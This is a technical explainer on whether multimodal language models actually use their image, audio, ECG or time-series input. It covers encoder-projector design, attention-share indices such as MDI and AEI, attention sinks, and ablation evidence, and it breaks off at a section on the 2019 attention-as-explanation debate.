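# Whether multimodal language models use their non-text input: attention maps, ablation, shuffling and probing

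## How images, sound and sensor readings enter a language model

A multimodal language model accepts images, sound recordings or sensor readings along with text, and answers in text. Some of these models answer questions about photographs, while others name the emotion in a recorded voice or interpret an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Developers build many of the openly published models by taking a language model already trained on text and attaching a component that turns the non-text input, called the signal here, into vectors of the kind the language model already handles. This approach is cheap and works well, but it leaves open whether a particular answer came from the signal or whether the model could have produced it from the words of the question alone. Researchers have investigated this by inspecting the model's internals while it answers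 and by changing the signal to see whether the answer changes.

### Encoder, projector, backbone

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) describe the usual design as having three parts. An encoder divides the signal into patches and computes a vector for each. A projector, which some papers call an adapter or connector, maps those vectors into the space of the language model's word vectors. The language backbone, a pretrained language model, takes the projected vectors and the text as one sequence and generates the answer.

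Language models work on tokens. A text token is a word or a fragment of one, which the backbone first replaces with a vector from a learned table. The projected vectors, or signal tokens, skip the table and go directly into the sequence. They need not correspond to any word, and they cannot be converted back into the original signal. *Compact and Decodable Electrocardiogram Text for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the vectors ECG models of this kind pass to the backbone do not decode into a waveform.

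LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that is still a common subject for this research, has three parts: CLIP, an image encoder that had learned to match pictures with captions; a projector of two small layers; and Vicuna, a conversational language model (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). A photograph enters at 336 by 336 pixels, and CLIP divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, which makes 576 signal tokens (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 has 24 layers in its encoder and 32 in its backbone (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). In the original LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes this step as H = WZ, where Z holds the encoder's vectors, W is the learned matrix and H holds the signal tokens.

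In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 117 text tokens on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with figures, so the image supplied about five-sixths of the tokens.

A heart trace, or ECG, goes through the same stages. *ECG-LLM* (Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) uses five seconds of a standard ECG, which records the heart from twelve angles, or leads, with 2,500 readings per lead. The encoder cuts each lead into 25 patches of 100 readings, a fifth of a second each, which gives 300 tokens for the whole trace. The researchers first trained this encoder without labels, by hiding three quarters of the patches and having it fill them in. A two-layer projector passes the tokens to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. The prompt starts with fixed instructions and the words "Here is the ECG:", followed by the ECG tokens and then the clinical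 question.

Signal tokens do not always outnumber the text. Wu and colleagues counted both kinds in several models, averaging over the benchmark questions they used:

| Model | Signal | Signal tokens | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | image | 3,584 | 119 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | video | about 2,300 | 14–15 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | image | 576 | 117 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | speech | 80–123 | 71 |
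| ChatTS-14B | time series | 33 | 67 |

Other designs use a different number of signal tokens, or none. InstructBLIP, an image model, uses 32 learned vectors to compress the picture, as *Visual Funnel* (2025) describes. *OpenTSLM* (2026), a family of models for medical time series, has two versions. The SoftPrompt version puts the series into the sequence, as LLaVA does with images. The Flamingo version keeps the series outside the sequence and adds layers to the backbone that attend to it, so a count of attention within the text sequence would miss the signal.

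A developer can also skip the encoder and write the readings out as digits, but a ten-second ECG then takes 80,000 tokens. Even with an encoder, part of the signal often arrives as text. OpenTSLM rescales every series before encoding it and includes the original average and spread in the prompt, such as "mean=61" for a heart rate. A model could use that text alone to answer whether the heart rate is high, and removing the signal tokens would not reveal that it had done so.

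### Attention, heads and layers

The backbone is a transformer, the architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. It keeps one vector for each token, called the token's hidden state, and updates all of these vectors at every layer. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. When signal and text share one sequence, information from the signal tokens can therefore reach the words only through attention.

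The formula, with the mask written in, is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Three learned matrices turn every hidden state into a query, a key and a value, and Q, K and V stack these for the whole sequence. (Every token has a query vector, including image patches, whereas "query tokens" are the words of the user's question.) The product QKᵀ scores each token's query against each token's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Softmax then exponentiates the scores in each row and divides the results by their sum, giving positive fractions that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These fractions are the attention weights, and the token's update is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

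The mask M is a table of zeros and minus infinities. A zero leaves a score unchanged, while minus infinity makes the corresponding weight exactly zero. If minus infinity falls on the score of 2 in the example, the other two weights become 0.73 and 0.27.

A layer runs this calculation several times in parallel with different learned matrices, and each run is called a head. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer and joined their outputs. The layer adds the result to the old hidden state, so a token's state keeps much of its earlier information and gains some from other tokens. Each attention weight belongs to one pair of tokens, at one head, in one layer. With about 700 tokens in the sequence, one head in LLaVA-1.5 produces about 240,000 weights that the mask does not force to zero. Any single figure for "attention to the image" is an average over many such sets of weights.

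### What the causal mask allows

The causal mask in a language model lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the order of the prompt determines which tokens can contain information about the non-text input. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the order in LLaVA-1.5 as system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), image, user's question and answer. The system prompt's tokens therefore contain no information about the image, while the question's tokens can draw on every image patch, and the answer's tokens can draw on both the patches and the question.

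This lets image information reach the answer indirectly. If the user asks what colour the car is, the token "colour" can attend to the patches that show the car in some middle layer, and its hidden state then contains some information about them. From the next layer on, the token that produces the answer can get this information by attending to "colour", without placing any weight on an image token. Kaduri and colleagues note that the hidden states of the image and question stay fixed once the model begins to write, so the information gathered by the question's tokens remains available for the whole answer. An answer can therefore contain a lot of image information even if the attention weight from answer to image is low. If the question comes before the image, this indirect route is unavailable because the question's tokens can't attend to the patches.

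### Why the signal might go unused

The backbone learned from text alone before it received any other input, and it learned from far more text than other data. According to Wu and colleagues, such backbones are pretrained on trillions of text tokens. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 558,000 image-text pairs and then on 665,000 instruction examples. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the first of these stages for the LLaVA design: the encoder and backbone stay frozen, and only the projector learns, from captions. By the time the backbone itself adapts, its text training has already made some answers to a question much more likely than others, so it can answer that a banana is yellow without using a picture.

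Training does not prevent a model from answering from the question alone. Selivanov and colleagues minimise the usual loss, −Σ log p(yₙ | y₍<ₙ₎, q, z), which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each correct answer token yₙ, given the earlier answer tokens, the question q and the signal tokens z. A correct guess from q alone lowers the loss as much as a correct reading of z. For the first 1,500 steps, they trained only the projector, partly to keep the small trainable additions to the backbone from learning to "rely mainly on the LLM's text priors". Where results stayed close to the score for always giving the most common answer, they still suspected that the model might be defaulting to that answer.

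Their figures for heart ultrasound findings show why high accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model uses the ECG. Only 0.4% of the patients had significant leakage of the pulmonary valve, so answering "no" for everybody would have been right 99.6% of the time. The model was right 99.2% of the time and caught just 5% of the real cases. For a thickened heart wall, which 19.5% of patients had, a constant "no" would score 80.5%. The model scored 91.1% and found three quarters of the cases. The question about the wall was the same for every patient, so its wording cannot explain that gain, which must come from the ECG.

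### Four meanings of "uses the signal"

Saying that a model "uses" the signal can mean that other tokens place attention weight on the signal tokens. It can mean that the backbone's hidden states encode something about the signal, which researchers check with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the signal from those states. It can mean causal use, where changing the signal's content changes the model's answer. Or it can mean that the model needs the signal to score well on a particular benchmark.

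These measures can disagree widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a test set asks whether the rhythm is regular in each of 100 ECGs, of which 90 are regular and 10 are not. Model A's answer tokens place 40% of their attention on the ECG, and a probe on its middle layers identifies the irregular traces almost every time, but A answers "regular" to everything and scores 90%. Model B's answer tokens place only 3% of their attention on the ECG, because they get the information they need from the question's tokens. B correctly flags all ten irregular traces, wrongly flags ten regular ones, and also scores 90%. Judging by attention, A seems to read ECGs better, and the two models' benchmark scores are the same. However, swapping the traces between patients changes B's answers and never changes A's. Even B can get the same score without the ECGs, since it would still score 90% if it answered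 "regular" whenever the ECG was missing.

Some of the four claims imply others. In the one-sequence design, if an answer depends on the signal, attention must somewhere carry content out of the signal tokens, and the hidden states along the way must encode that content, though a given probe may fail to find it. If accuracy falls when the signal is removed, some answers must have changed, possibly because the removal itself disrupted the model. None of these implications holds in reverse. Attention and accuracy results can also diverge in real models, not only in invented ones. On MMMU-Pro, Wu and colleagues found that removing the image reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy most on the questions where its attention was most heavily weighted towards text.

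A researcher's access to a model determines which of the four claims they can test. Attention weights and hidden states are intermediate numbers inside the running model, and outsiders can record them only if the developer has released the model's parameters, known as "open weights". With a closed model, outsiders see only the inputs and outputs. OpenTSLM tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o this way, asking it to recognise physical activities from accelerometer readings. GPT-4o's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 2.95 out of 100 when it received the readings as digits and 10.83 when it received them as a plot. The format clearly affected the score, but the scores don't show whether the model failed to encode the movement or encoded it and still answered badly. Outside evidence on closed frontier models is also behavioural, so it can help show whether the signal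 changes the output and whether a benchmark requires the signal, but not what the model attends to or encodes.

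## Measuring how attention is split between text and signal

To summarize how the millions of attention weights behind an answer are split between text and signal, researchers must choose which tokens' attention to count, which layers to include, what to average first, and whether to compare totals or averages per token. Some of these choices can reverse the conclusion.

### From attention weights to an index

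Wu and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Let the model answer a question. For each token of the answer, record the weights it places on earlier tokens, at every head in the chosen layers. They examined the first two, middle two and last two layers separately.
2. Average the weights over heads and layers, which leaves one number for each earlier token.
3. Drop the weights on the answer's own earlier words, and rescale the rest so that the weights on the input tokens sum to 1.
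4. Sort the input tokens into text and signal, and add up the weights in each group.
5. Average over the tokens of the answer, then over the questions in the benchmark.

Separating visual tokens from text tokens is simple in principle, because many models mark where an image begins and ends with special tokens. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (2026) uses these markers to find the visual tokens, excludes the system prompt and the special tokens, and counts everything else as text. Excluding the system prompt can greatly change the measured split, since in some models it receives most of the attention.

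Memory is a practical limit because the full set of attention weights grows with the square of the sequence length. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, had to drop two model families because extracting the weights exhausted an 80 GB GPU, even for versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Recording only the weights of the last token, from which the model predicts the next word, uses less memory. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) does this at each layer, averaging over heads and then adding up the weights on visual and text tokens. This covers one step of the answer, whereas Wu and colleagues' procedure covers every step.

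Let T be the total attention on text and S the total on the signal, and let m and n be the numbers of text and signal tokens. The attention share of text is

P = T / (T + S)

and the per-token attention is T / m for text and S / n for the signal. Wu and colleagues' Modality Dominance Index (MDI) divides one per-token figure by the other:

MDI = (T / m) / (S / n)

An MDI above 1 means that an average text token receives more attention than an average signal token, which is what "text dominance" refers to here. Their second measure, the Attention Efficiency Index (AEI), divides the attention share of text by its share of the tokens, q = m / (m + n):

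AEI = P / q

An AEI of 2 means that text receives twice the attention it would get if every token received the same amount.

### A worked example

Wu and colleagues measured attention in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open image model. On average, 118.6 text tokens received 45.6% of the attention and 3,584 image tokens received 54.4%. Text made up only 3.2% of the tokens, so its AEI was 0.456 / 0.032, or 14.2. Its MDI was 33.1. The same measurement therefore supports saying both that most of the attention goes to the image and that a text token gets 33 times as much attention as an image token.

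Dividing 0.456 by 118.6 gives an average attention of 0.0038 per text token, and dividing 0.544 by 3,584 gives 0.00015 per image token. The ratio is about 25 rather than 33.1 because Wu and colleagues calculated per-token attention separately for each question, averaged those results, and only then divided text by image. Their method gives short questions more influence, since the same share of attention spread over fewer tokens is a larger amount per token.

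Two invented questions show the effect. One has 60 text tokens and the other 180, and text receives 45% of the attention in both. Attention per text token is 0.0075 in the first and 0.0025 in the second, for an average of 0.0050. Dividing 45% by the average length of 120 tokens instead gives 0.00375. If each question also has 3,584 image tokens, averaging the per-token figures gives an MDI of 32.6, and using the average length gives 24.4. Either method is acceptable, but a paper has to state which it used. Wu and colleagues calculated AEI from the averages, so a reader can reproduce the 14.2 directly.

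The order of averaging can also lower the index. For ChatTS-14B, a model that answers questions about time series, dividing the averages gives 5.9, while the published MDI is 3.5. The published figure is probably lower because some questions came with very short series, which raised the average attention per series token.

### When share and index disagree

ChatTS and GraphGPT-7B, a model that answers questions about graphs (networks of linked items), both place around nine-tenths of their attention on text in the last two layers. Their MDIs nevertheless fall on opposite sides of 1, as Wu and colleagues' figures show:

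| Last two layers | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (image) | ChatTS-14B (time series) | GraphGPT-7B (graph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 118.6 | 67.1 | 596.9 |
| Signal tokens | 3,584 | 32.5 | 24.5 |
| Text's share of tokens | 3.2% | 67.4% | 96.1% |
| Text's share of attention | 45.6% | 92.4% | 86.0% |
| MDI | 33.10 | 3.52 | 0.20 |
| AEI | 14.24 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| Highest possible AEI | 31.2 | 1.48 | 1.04 |

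GraphGPT's prompts contain almost 600 text tokens and only about 25 graph tokens. The graph tokens receive 14% of the attention in total, but each one receives about five times as much as a text token. Text therefore has the larger share of attention in GraphGPT, while the image has a slightly larger share than text in Qwen2.5-VL. MDI reverses the order in both models.

The last row of the table, which follows from the definition, shows a weakness of AEI. Text can't receive more than 100% of the attention, so AEI, unlike MDI, can't exceed 1 / q. If ChatTS put no attention on its time series, its AEI would be only 1.48, about a tenth of the AEI of Qwen2.5-VL, which places most of its attention on the image. AEI is therefore a poor basis for comparing models with different mixes of tokens.

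### Results across five kinds of signal

Wu and colleagues applied both indices to ten model-benchmark pairs. The image models answered exam questions from MMMU-Pro, the video models answered questions about long clips, and Qwen2-Audio identified the emotion in recorded speech.

| Model | Signal | MDI, first two layers | MDI, middle two | MDI, last two | AEI, last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | image | 2.26 | 21.12 | 33.10 | 14.24 |
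| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | image | 3.84 | 54.96 | 26.03 | 13.95 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | image | 9.33 | 92.21 | 24.46 | 14.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | image | 1.91 | 8.07 | 15.63 | 3.36 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | image | 2.27 | 3.78 | 28.39 | 2.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | video | 10.72 | 74.13 | 86.95 | 47.84 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | video | 19.14 | 140.10 | 157.53 | 76.26 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | speech | 1.02 | 3.24 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| ChatTS-14B | time series | 1.52 | 4.37 | 3.52 | 1.37 |
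| GraphGPT-7B | graph | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Text dominance appears for every signal except graphs, but its size varies widely. In Qwen2-Audio's last layers, a text token and an audio token receive nearly the same attention. Text dominance is highest in VideoLLaMA3, whose prompts contained about 15 text tokens and 2,300 video tokens, yet the video still received 50.9% of the attention.

Wu and colleagues conclude that text dominance typically grows in deeper layers. Their table is better evidence for an increase after the first layers than for a steady rise, because MDI is highest in the middle layers in four of the ten rows, including those for the two largest models. The effect of model size also differs between layers. From the 7B to the 72B version of Qwen2.5-VL, MDI more than quadruples in the middle layers but falls in the last ones.

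The Kimi-VL row appears to contain an error. If the token counts stay the same, MDI and AEI both rise with text's share of attention, but Kimi-VL's published MDI rises with depth while its AEI falls from 3.91 to 2.59. The paper's more detailed figures support the AEI values, since text's share of attention drops from 71.5% in the first layers to 47.4% in the last. The per-token averages for the last layers, 0.0070 for text and 0.0025 for the image, give an MDI of 2.8, about a tenth of the published 28.39. Kimi-VL is therefore probably an exception to the trend with depth.

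### Repeating the signal

Wu and colleagues suspected that encoders spread the same information over too many tokens, leaving little attention for each. To test this, they kept the text fixed and repeated the signal tokens five or ten times, which added no new information.

| MDI, last two layers | Original | Signal × 5 | Signal × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 |
| ChatTS-14B | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 |
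| GraphGPT-7B | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 |

MDI rose in all three models, and GraphGPT went from favouring graph tokens to favouring text. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their explanation. They found the reverse effect when they removed image tokens from LLaVA. They caution that the copies may have disturbed the model's information about token positions.

With ten copies, the series' total share of attention grew from 7.6% to about 12%, even though text became almost five times as dominant by the MDI's measure. Text's share of attention is the AEI multiplied by text's share of the tokens. ChatTS had about 67 text tokens, 325 series tokens and an AEI of 5.13, so text held roughly 88% of the attention, down from 92.4%.

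Averaging over heads can produce this kind of rise even if no head changes the relative weight it gives a text token and a signal token. Suppose an input has one text token and one signal token, and the model has two heads. Head A places 1% of its attention on the text and 99% on the signal, and head B does the opposite. Each token averages 50%, so the MDI is 1. If the signal token is replaced with ten copies that all score the same as the original, the text token keeps the same weight relative to any one copy within each head. Head A's split barely changes because nearly all its attention was already on the signal, and head B's total for the signal rises only from 1% to about 9%. Averaged over both heads, the text token now gets 45% and each copy gets 5.5%, for an MDI of 8.3.

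The repetition test therefore shows that MDI is sensitive to the number of tokens, but not that a longer signal has less influence on the answer. Much of the gap between video's MDI of 157 and speech's 1.16 could arise because video has 2,300 tokens and speech about 100. Length doesn't fully explain text dominance, since ChatTS showed it with only half as many series tokens as words.

### The same model measured in different ways

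In 2024, before these indices existed, Chen and colleagues made similar measurements on LLaVA-1.5-7B while developing FastV, a method that speeds up models by discarding image tokens partway through. They used 1,000 image-text pairs from captioning, question-answering and reasoning tasks, and divided the tokens into four groups: system prompt, image, user's instruction and earlier output. They calculated "attention allocation" by adding up the attention each group receives in a layer, and "attention efficiency" by dividing that total by the number of tokens in the group.

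In the first two layers, an image token received about half as much attention as a system-prompt token. In the remaining 30 layers, the system prompt received 85% of all attention, and each of its tokens received 472 times as much as an image token. Most of the attention in those layers therefore went to neither the image nor the user's words. Researchers use the term "attention sinks" for tokens that attract this much attention but contribute little content. The 472-fold ratio is not an MDI, because it compares the image with the system prompt alone.

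Wang, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *MINT*, found that attention shifted abruptly between the first three layers of the same model when it answered prompts about 500 photographs. Most of the attention went to the image in the first layer, to the user's question in the second, and to the system prompt from the third onwards. An average over the "first two layers" therefore combines two quite different patterns.

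Other measurements of LLaVA-1.5-7B give very different figures for the image's share of attention. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), text tokens' attention to the image falls tenfold over the first four layers and settles at about 4% after layer 18. Wu and colleagues reported 28.4% for the last two layers. They measured attention from the answer's tokens, excluded attention to earlier output and rescaled the rest, which raises the image's share. They also used different questions.

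MDI also varies with the task and with further training. *Information Router for Mitigating Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2026) reports MDIs between 192 and 198 for LLaVA-1.5-7B fine-tuned on school science questions, compared with Wu and colleagues' maximum of 15.63 for the original model. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, the paper's three fine-tuning methods produced MDIs of 82, 91 and 125. The model with the highest MDI was also the most accurate, at 43.5%, while the one with the lowest scored 28.2%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with video, Wu and colleagues' MDI for the last layers was 87 on one benchmark and 524 on another.

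*Look on Demand* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured attention scores before the softmax instead of the weights after it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the average score for text was about 2.5 times the average for the image, across all layers. This ratio is hard to interpret because adding the same amount to every score changes the ratio but not the attention weights. For example, scores of 12 and 11 produce the same weights as scores of 2 and 1, but the ratio drops from 2 to 1.09. The scores can also be negative, as Zhang and colleagues note for LLaVA-1.6-7B, where the image had the higher total score only in the early layers.

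Taking the maximum over heads instead of the average gives yet another profile. Wu and colleagues averaged over heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that 95% of the attention went to the image in the first two layers, and less at each later stage. For each word of the model's reasoning, *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) uses only the head that attends most to the image. Measured this way, attention to the image in Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B is weak in the early layers, peaks in the middle ones and weakens again in the late ones, and it is strongest for the first few words of the reasoning. These models are newer, so the method may not account for the whole difference, but an average over heads can hide a few that attend strongly to the image.

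### Audio receives more attention than images

The share of attention a model gives to non-text input can depend on the type of signal. Park, Li and Qiu (2026), in *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, compared signals within one model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, using 100 items of each kind. At the second layer, text positions placed 16.2% of their attention on audio, 3.6% on images and 3.9% on video. The benchmarks differed, so they also presented 40 passages both as speech and as pictures of a printed page, with the same questions. The speech drew more attention on every passage, 2.3 times as much on average, and more per token. Since the wording was identical, the difference must come from how the model encodes and processes the two formats.

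Attention to audio still declines with depth. *AudioTETRIS* (2026) reports that when Qwen2-Audio processed recordings of people reading aloud, audio made up 85% of the tokens and received 76.9% of the attention in early layers, 46.7% in middle layers and 40.6% in late layers. The early figure consists largely of audio tokens attending to one another, so it is weak evidence about whether the text tokens use the recording. The late figure corresponds to an MDI of about 8, compared with the 1.16 that Wu and colleagues found for the same model family on prompts with far fewer audio tokens.

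When a model takes several signals, text can make the others hard to compare. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that text took the overwhelming majority of last-layer attention in a model that also received video and audio. The paper therefore excludes text and rescales the remaining weights, which then measure the balance between video and audio but not how much of the total attention either receives.

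### Attention to examples in the prompt

Users can also put solved examples in a prompt, such as several captioned photographs followed by one for the model to caption. Attention to these in-context examples is a separate measurement from attention to the image the model is asked about. Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, gave several models five such examples. LLaVA and Idefics2, another open image model, placed the most attention on the opening text at every layer. InstructBLIP instead concentrated on the images in its middle and late layers and ignored the captions. It was the only model in the comparison whose backbone stayed frozen throughout training.

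Replacing the example images with black rectangles barely changed the distribution of attention, so it depended little on what the images showed. InstructBLIP produced better captions on two of the three benchmarks when the example images were black, even though it attended heavily to them.

Wang and Li studied a task in which the examples were essential. Each image showed a group of coloured shapes with one odd item, and four solved examples indicated whether to name the item's colour or its shape. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 63.6% of the problems correctly with images and 88.4% with the same problems as text. Without examples, it did slightly better with images than with text, so the gap came from the examples.

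They then compared the per-token attention from the prompt's last token to the examples' text and images. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text received more attention than images at every layer, and the images received almost none. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, layers that attended more to text alternated with layers that attended more to images. In both models, only a few heads attended noticeably to the examples.

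Wang and Li found that the tokens of each example's answer, such as "green", attended strongly to the odd item in the matching image in the middle layers, whether or not the model went on to answer the real question correctly. The last token attended to those answers and items only in later layers, so measuring its attention alone would miss the point where the models read the example images. A check on 50 questions about more realistic images showed the same sequence, with the relevant regions receiving three to nine times as much attention as others in the middle layers.

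Wang and Li also tested whether this attention mattered by spreading it evenly over the image tokens. Accuracy with four examples fell from 69.1% to 45.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, almost exactly its score without examples, and from 72.9% to 50.6% in Gemma-3-12B. The distribution of attention within the images clearly mattered, even in a model whose last token gave the example images almost no attention. Because the change flattened attention over image tokens in general, it can't separate the contribution of the example images from that of the query image. It may also have damaged the models in other ways, since Gemma-3-27B fell from 78.6% to zero, far below the 44–48% that the models scored without examples.

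## What attention weights can and cannot show

An attention weight does not show what the attended token contained or what later layers did with the result. In multimodal models, either factor can make a large weight unimportant or a small one decisive.

### Attention sinks

Each token's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to transfer still has to put that weight somewhere. Language models learn to place much of it on attention sinks, typically one or two tokens near the start of the prompt. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first token attends only to itself under the causal mask, so its hidden state holds no information about the rest of the input.

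Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured sinks in ten image models, using questions about small details in large photographs. For each model they found the text token that received the most attention from the question. In the seven models whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt, this single token took between 49% and 77% of the question's attention. Five of the ten models show the range:

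| Model | Text sink's share of the question's attention | Image sinks' share of the attention within the image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% | 66% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65% | 24% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62% | 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 49% | 76% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 63% |

An index that sorts tokens only into text and non-text counts attention to the first token as attention to text. Suppose a prompt has 100 text tokens and 500 image tokens, and the first token receives 60% of the attention, the other text tokens 15% and the image tokens 25%. The MDI, the ratio of attention per text token to attention per image token, is 15. Excluding the first token lowers it to about 3. If the remaining attention is rescaled to total 100%, text's share falls from 75% to 37.5%, and most of the attention is on the image.

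Wu and colleagues' published procedure has no step that removes the first token, so attention sinks probably account for part of the text dominance they report. In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, a study of clinical models, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) set the first token's attention weight to zero. This doesn't remove the sink in every model. In InternVL3-8B the sink is a newline in the system prompt, and in Gemma-4 it is a marker that opens a turn. It is safer to measure the attention each text token receives and check whether one dominates.

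### Sinks inside the image

Image tokens can also be attention sinks. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same few image patches drew high attention whether the model was processing the word "knife" or "cup". Most of these patches showed background, and their hidden states had extreme values in the same two dimensions as the token that marks the start of the text. Blocking attention from text tokens to these patches hardly changed performance, while blocking it to the same number of randomly chosen image tokens reduced performance substantially.

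Zhang and colleagues traced the effect to the patches' keys, the vectors that determine how much attention a token attracts. In four models, they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, and those tokens then received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. When they instead removed from each image sink the part of its key that pointed in the text sink's direction, the attention went to the text sink rather than the rest of the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose from 57% to 67%, averaged over the layers they probed. Judged by attention, this looks like a shift towards text, but 99% of the answers stayed the same.

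Deleting the sinks has the same result. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) removed them from LLaVA-1.5-7B's input. The average benchmark score went from 52.7 to 52.8, and the attention the sinks had received moved to sinks in the system prompt.

Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens. The text sink usually falls outside that window, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. Zhang and colleagues found that these tokens, unlike the sinks in the other models, contribute heavily to the output of their layers, and that altering their keys changed the model's predictions. A heavily attended image patch, such as a patch of sky, may therefore affect the predictions of one model but not those of another.

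Sinks can also appear or disappear for reasons unrelated to the question. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) looked for the extreme hidden values that usually accompany image sinks in 25 models and found them in ten. In nine of those ten, they could create or remove the values by changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice. The models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts. Ngnawé and colleagues also found that the threshold Kang and colleagues used to identify sinks flags at least 83% of image tokens in 21 of the 25 models, so researchers can't apply it to a new model without checking it.

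Image sinks inflate the image's share of attention, just as text sinks inflate the text's, so removing only the text sink biases the comparison towards the image.

### Large weights on small values

A token can have a key that attracts almost every query and a value close to zero, in which case it receives a lot of attention but passes on very little. Here is an invented case with two tokens and two-dimensional values:

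| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text sink | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| Image token | 0.1 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.3) | 0.30 |

The text sink receives nine times as much attention, but the image token contributes more than three times as much to the update.

Kang and colleagues measure this contribution as the length of a vector, ‖α x W‖. Here α is the attention weight, x is the attended token's hidden state, and W combines the value matrix with the matrix that maps the head's output back into the hidden state. By this measure, LLaVA's image sinks contributed much less than its other image tokens. Zhang and colleagues report this gap in four models, where the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output.

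Researchers can use this quantity instead of the raw weight to calculate an attention share or an MDI. It corrects for small values but still doesn't measure influence on the answer, because two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, and later layers may not use the direction in which a contribution points.

### Averages over heads

Averaging attention across heads can make a layer appear to make little use of the image even when some of its heads attend mostly to it. If two of a layer's 32 heads place 90% of their attention on the image and the other 30 place 2% there, the layer's average is only 7.5%.

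To find such heads, Kang and colleagues first discarded every head that placed less than 20% of its attention on the image. Some of the remaining heads still directed most of their image attention to sinks, so they then calculated the fraction of each head's image attention that went to other tokens. Heads with a high fraction tended to concentrate on the object in the question, such as a skateboard or a red coat, while heads with a low fraction had scattered patterns.

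### Mixing across layers

By the later layers, a token's hidden state also contains information from other tokens. Suppose half the content of a question token's state came from the image in an earlier layer, and the answer token places 80% of its attention on that question token and 4% on the image. The attention map for this layer shows only the 4%. Including the image content that arrives through the question token raises the image's share to 44% (4% plus half of 80%), if the value vectors are of similar size.

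In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025) criticise earlier work for judging importance from single layers. They instead use relevancy maps, which follow each input token's contribution through all the layers. When they gave InstructBLIP a completely black image and asked for a description, fewer than 10% of the image tokens (at most three of 32) held more than half of the image's relevance. Other meaningless images and other questions produced a similar pattern.

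The black image contained nothing to find, so the concentration must come from the model itself. A hot spot on a real photograph may partly reflect the same effect. Subtracting the map for a blank image is a simple way to check. Relevancy maps are also built from attention weights, combined with gradients, so they don't independently test what the model uses.

Patches also exchange information inside the image encoder, before they reach the backbone. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, added noise to an image, restored one token's clean hidden state at a time, and measured how much of the original output returned. In CLIP, the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the object in question was only 0.062. In six larger models, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09.

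Their measure of overlap somewhat exaggerates the mismatch. It divides the area shared by patch and object by their combined area, so a patch entirely inside an object 20 patches large scores only 0.05. One of their examples of a misplaced but influential token scores 0.049. Other influential tokens didn't overlap the object at all, which is better evidence for their conclusion. Still, a map that highlights the background does not prove that the model missed the object, since information about the object may have moved to the background patches.

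### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Before multimodal language models became common, researchers argued about the same inference in small text classifiers. In these classifiers, a recurrent network processed the words in order, producing one state per word, and a single attention layer averaged those states to classify the text.

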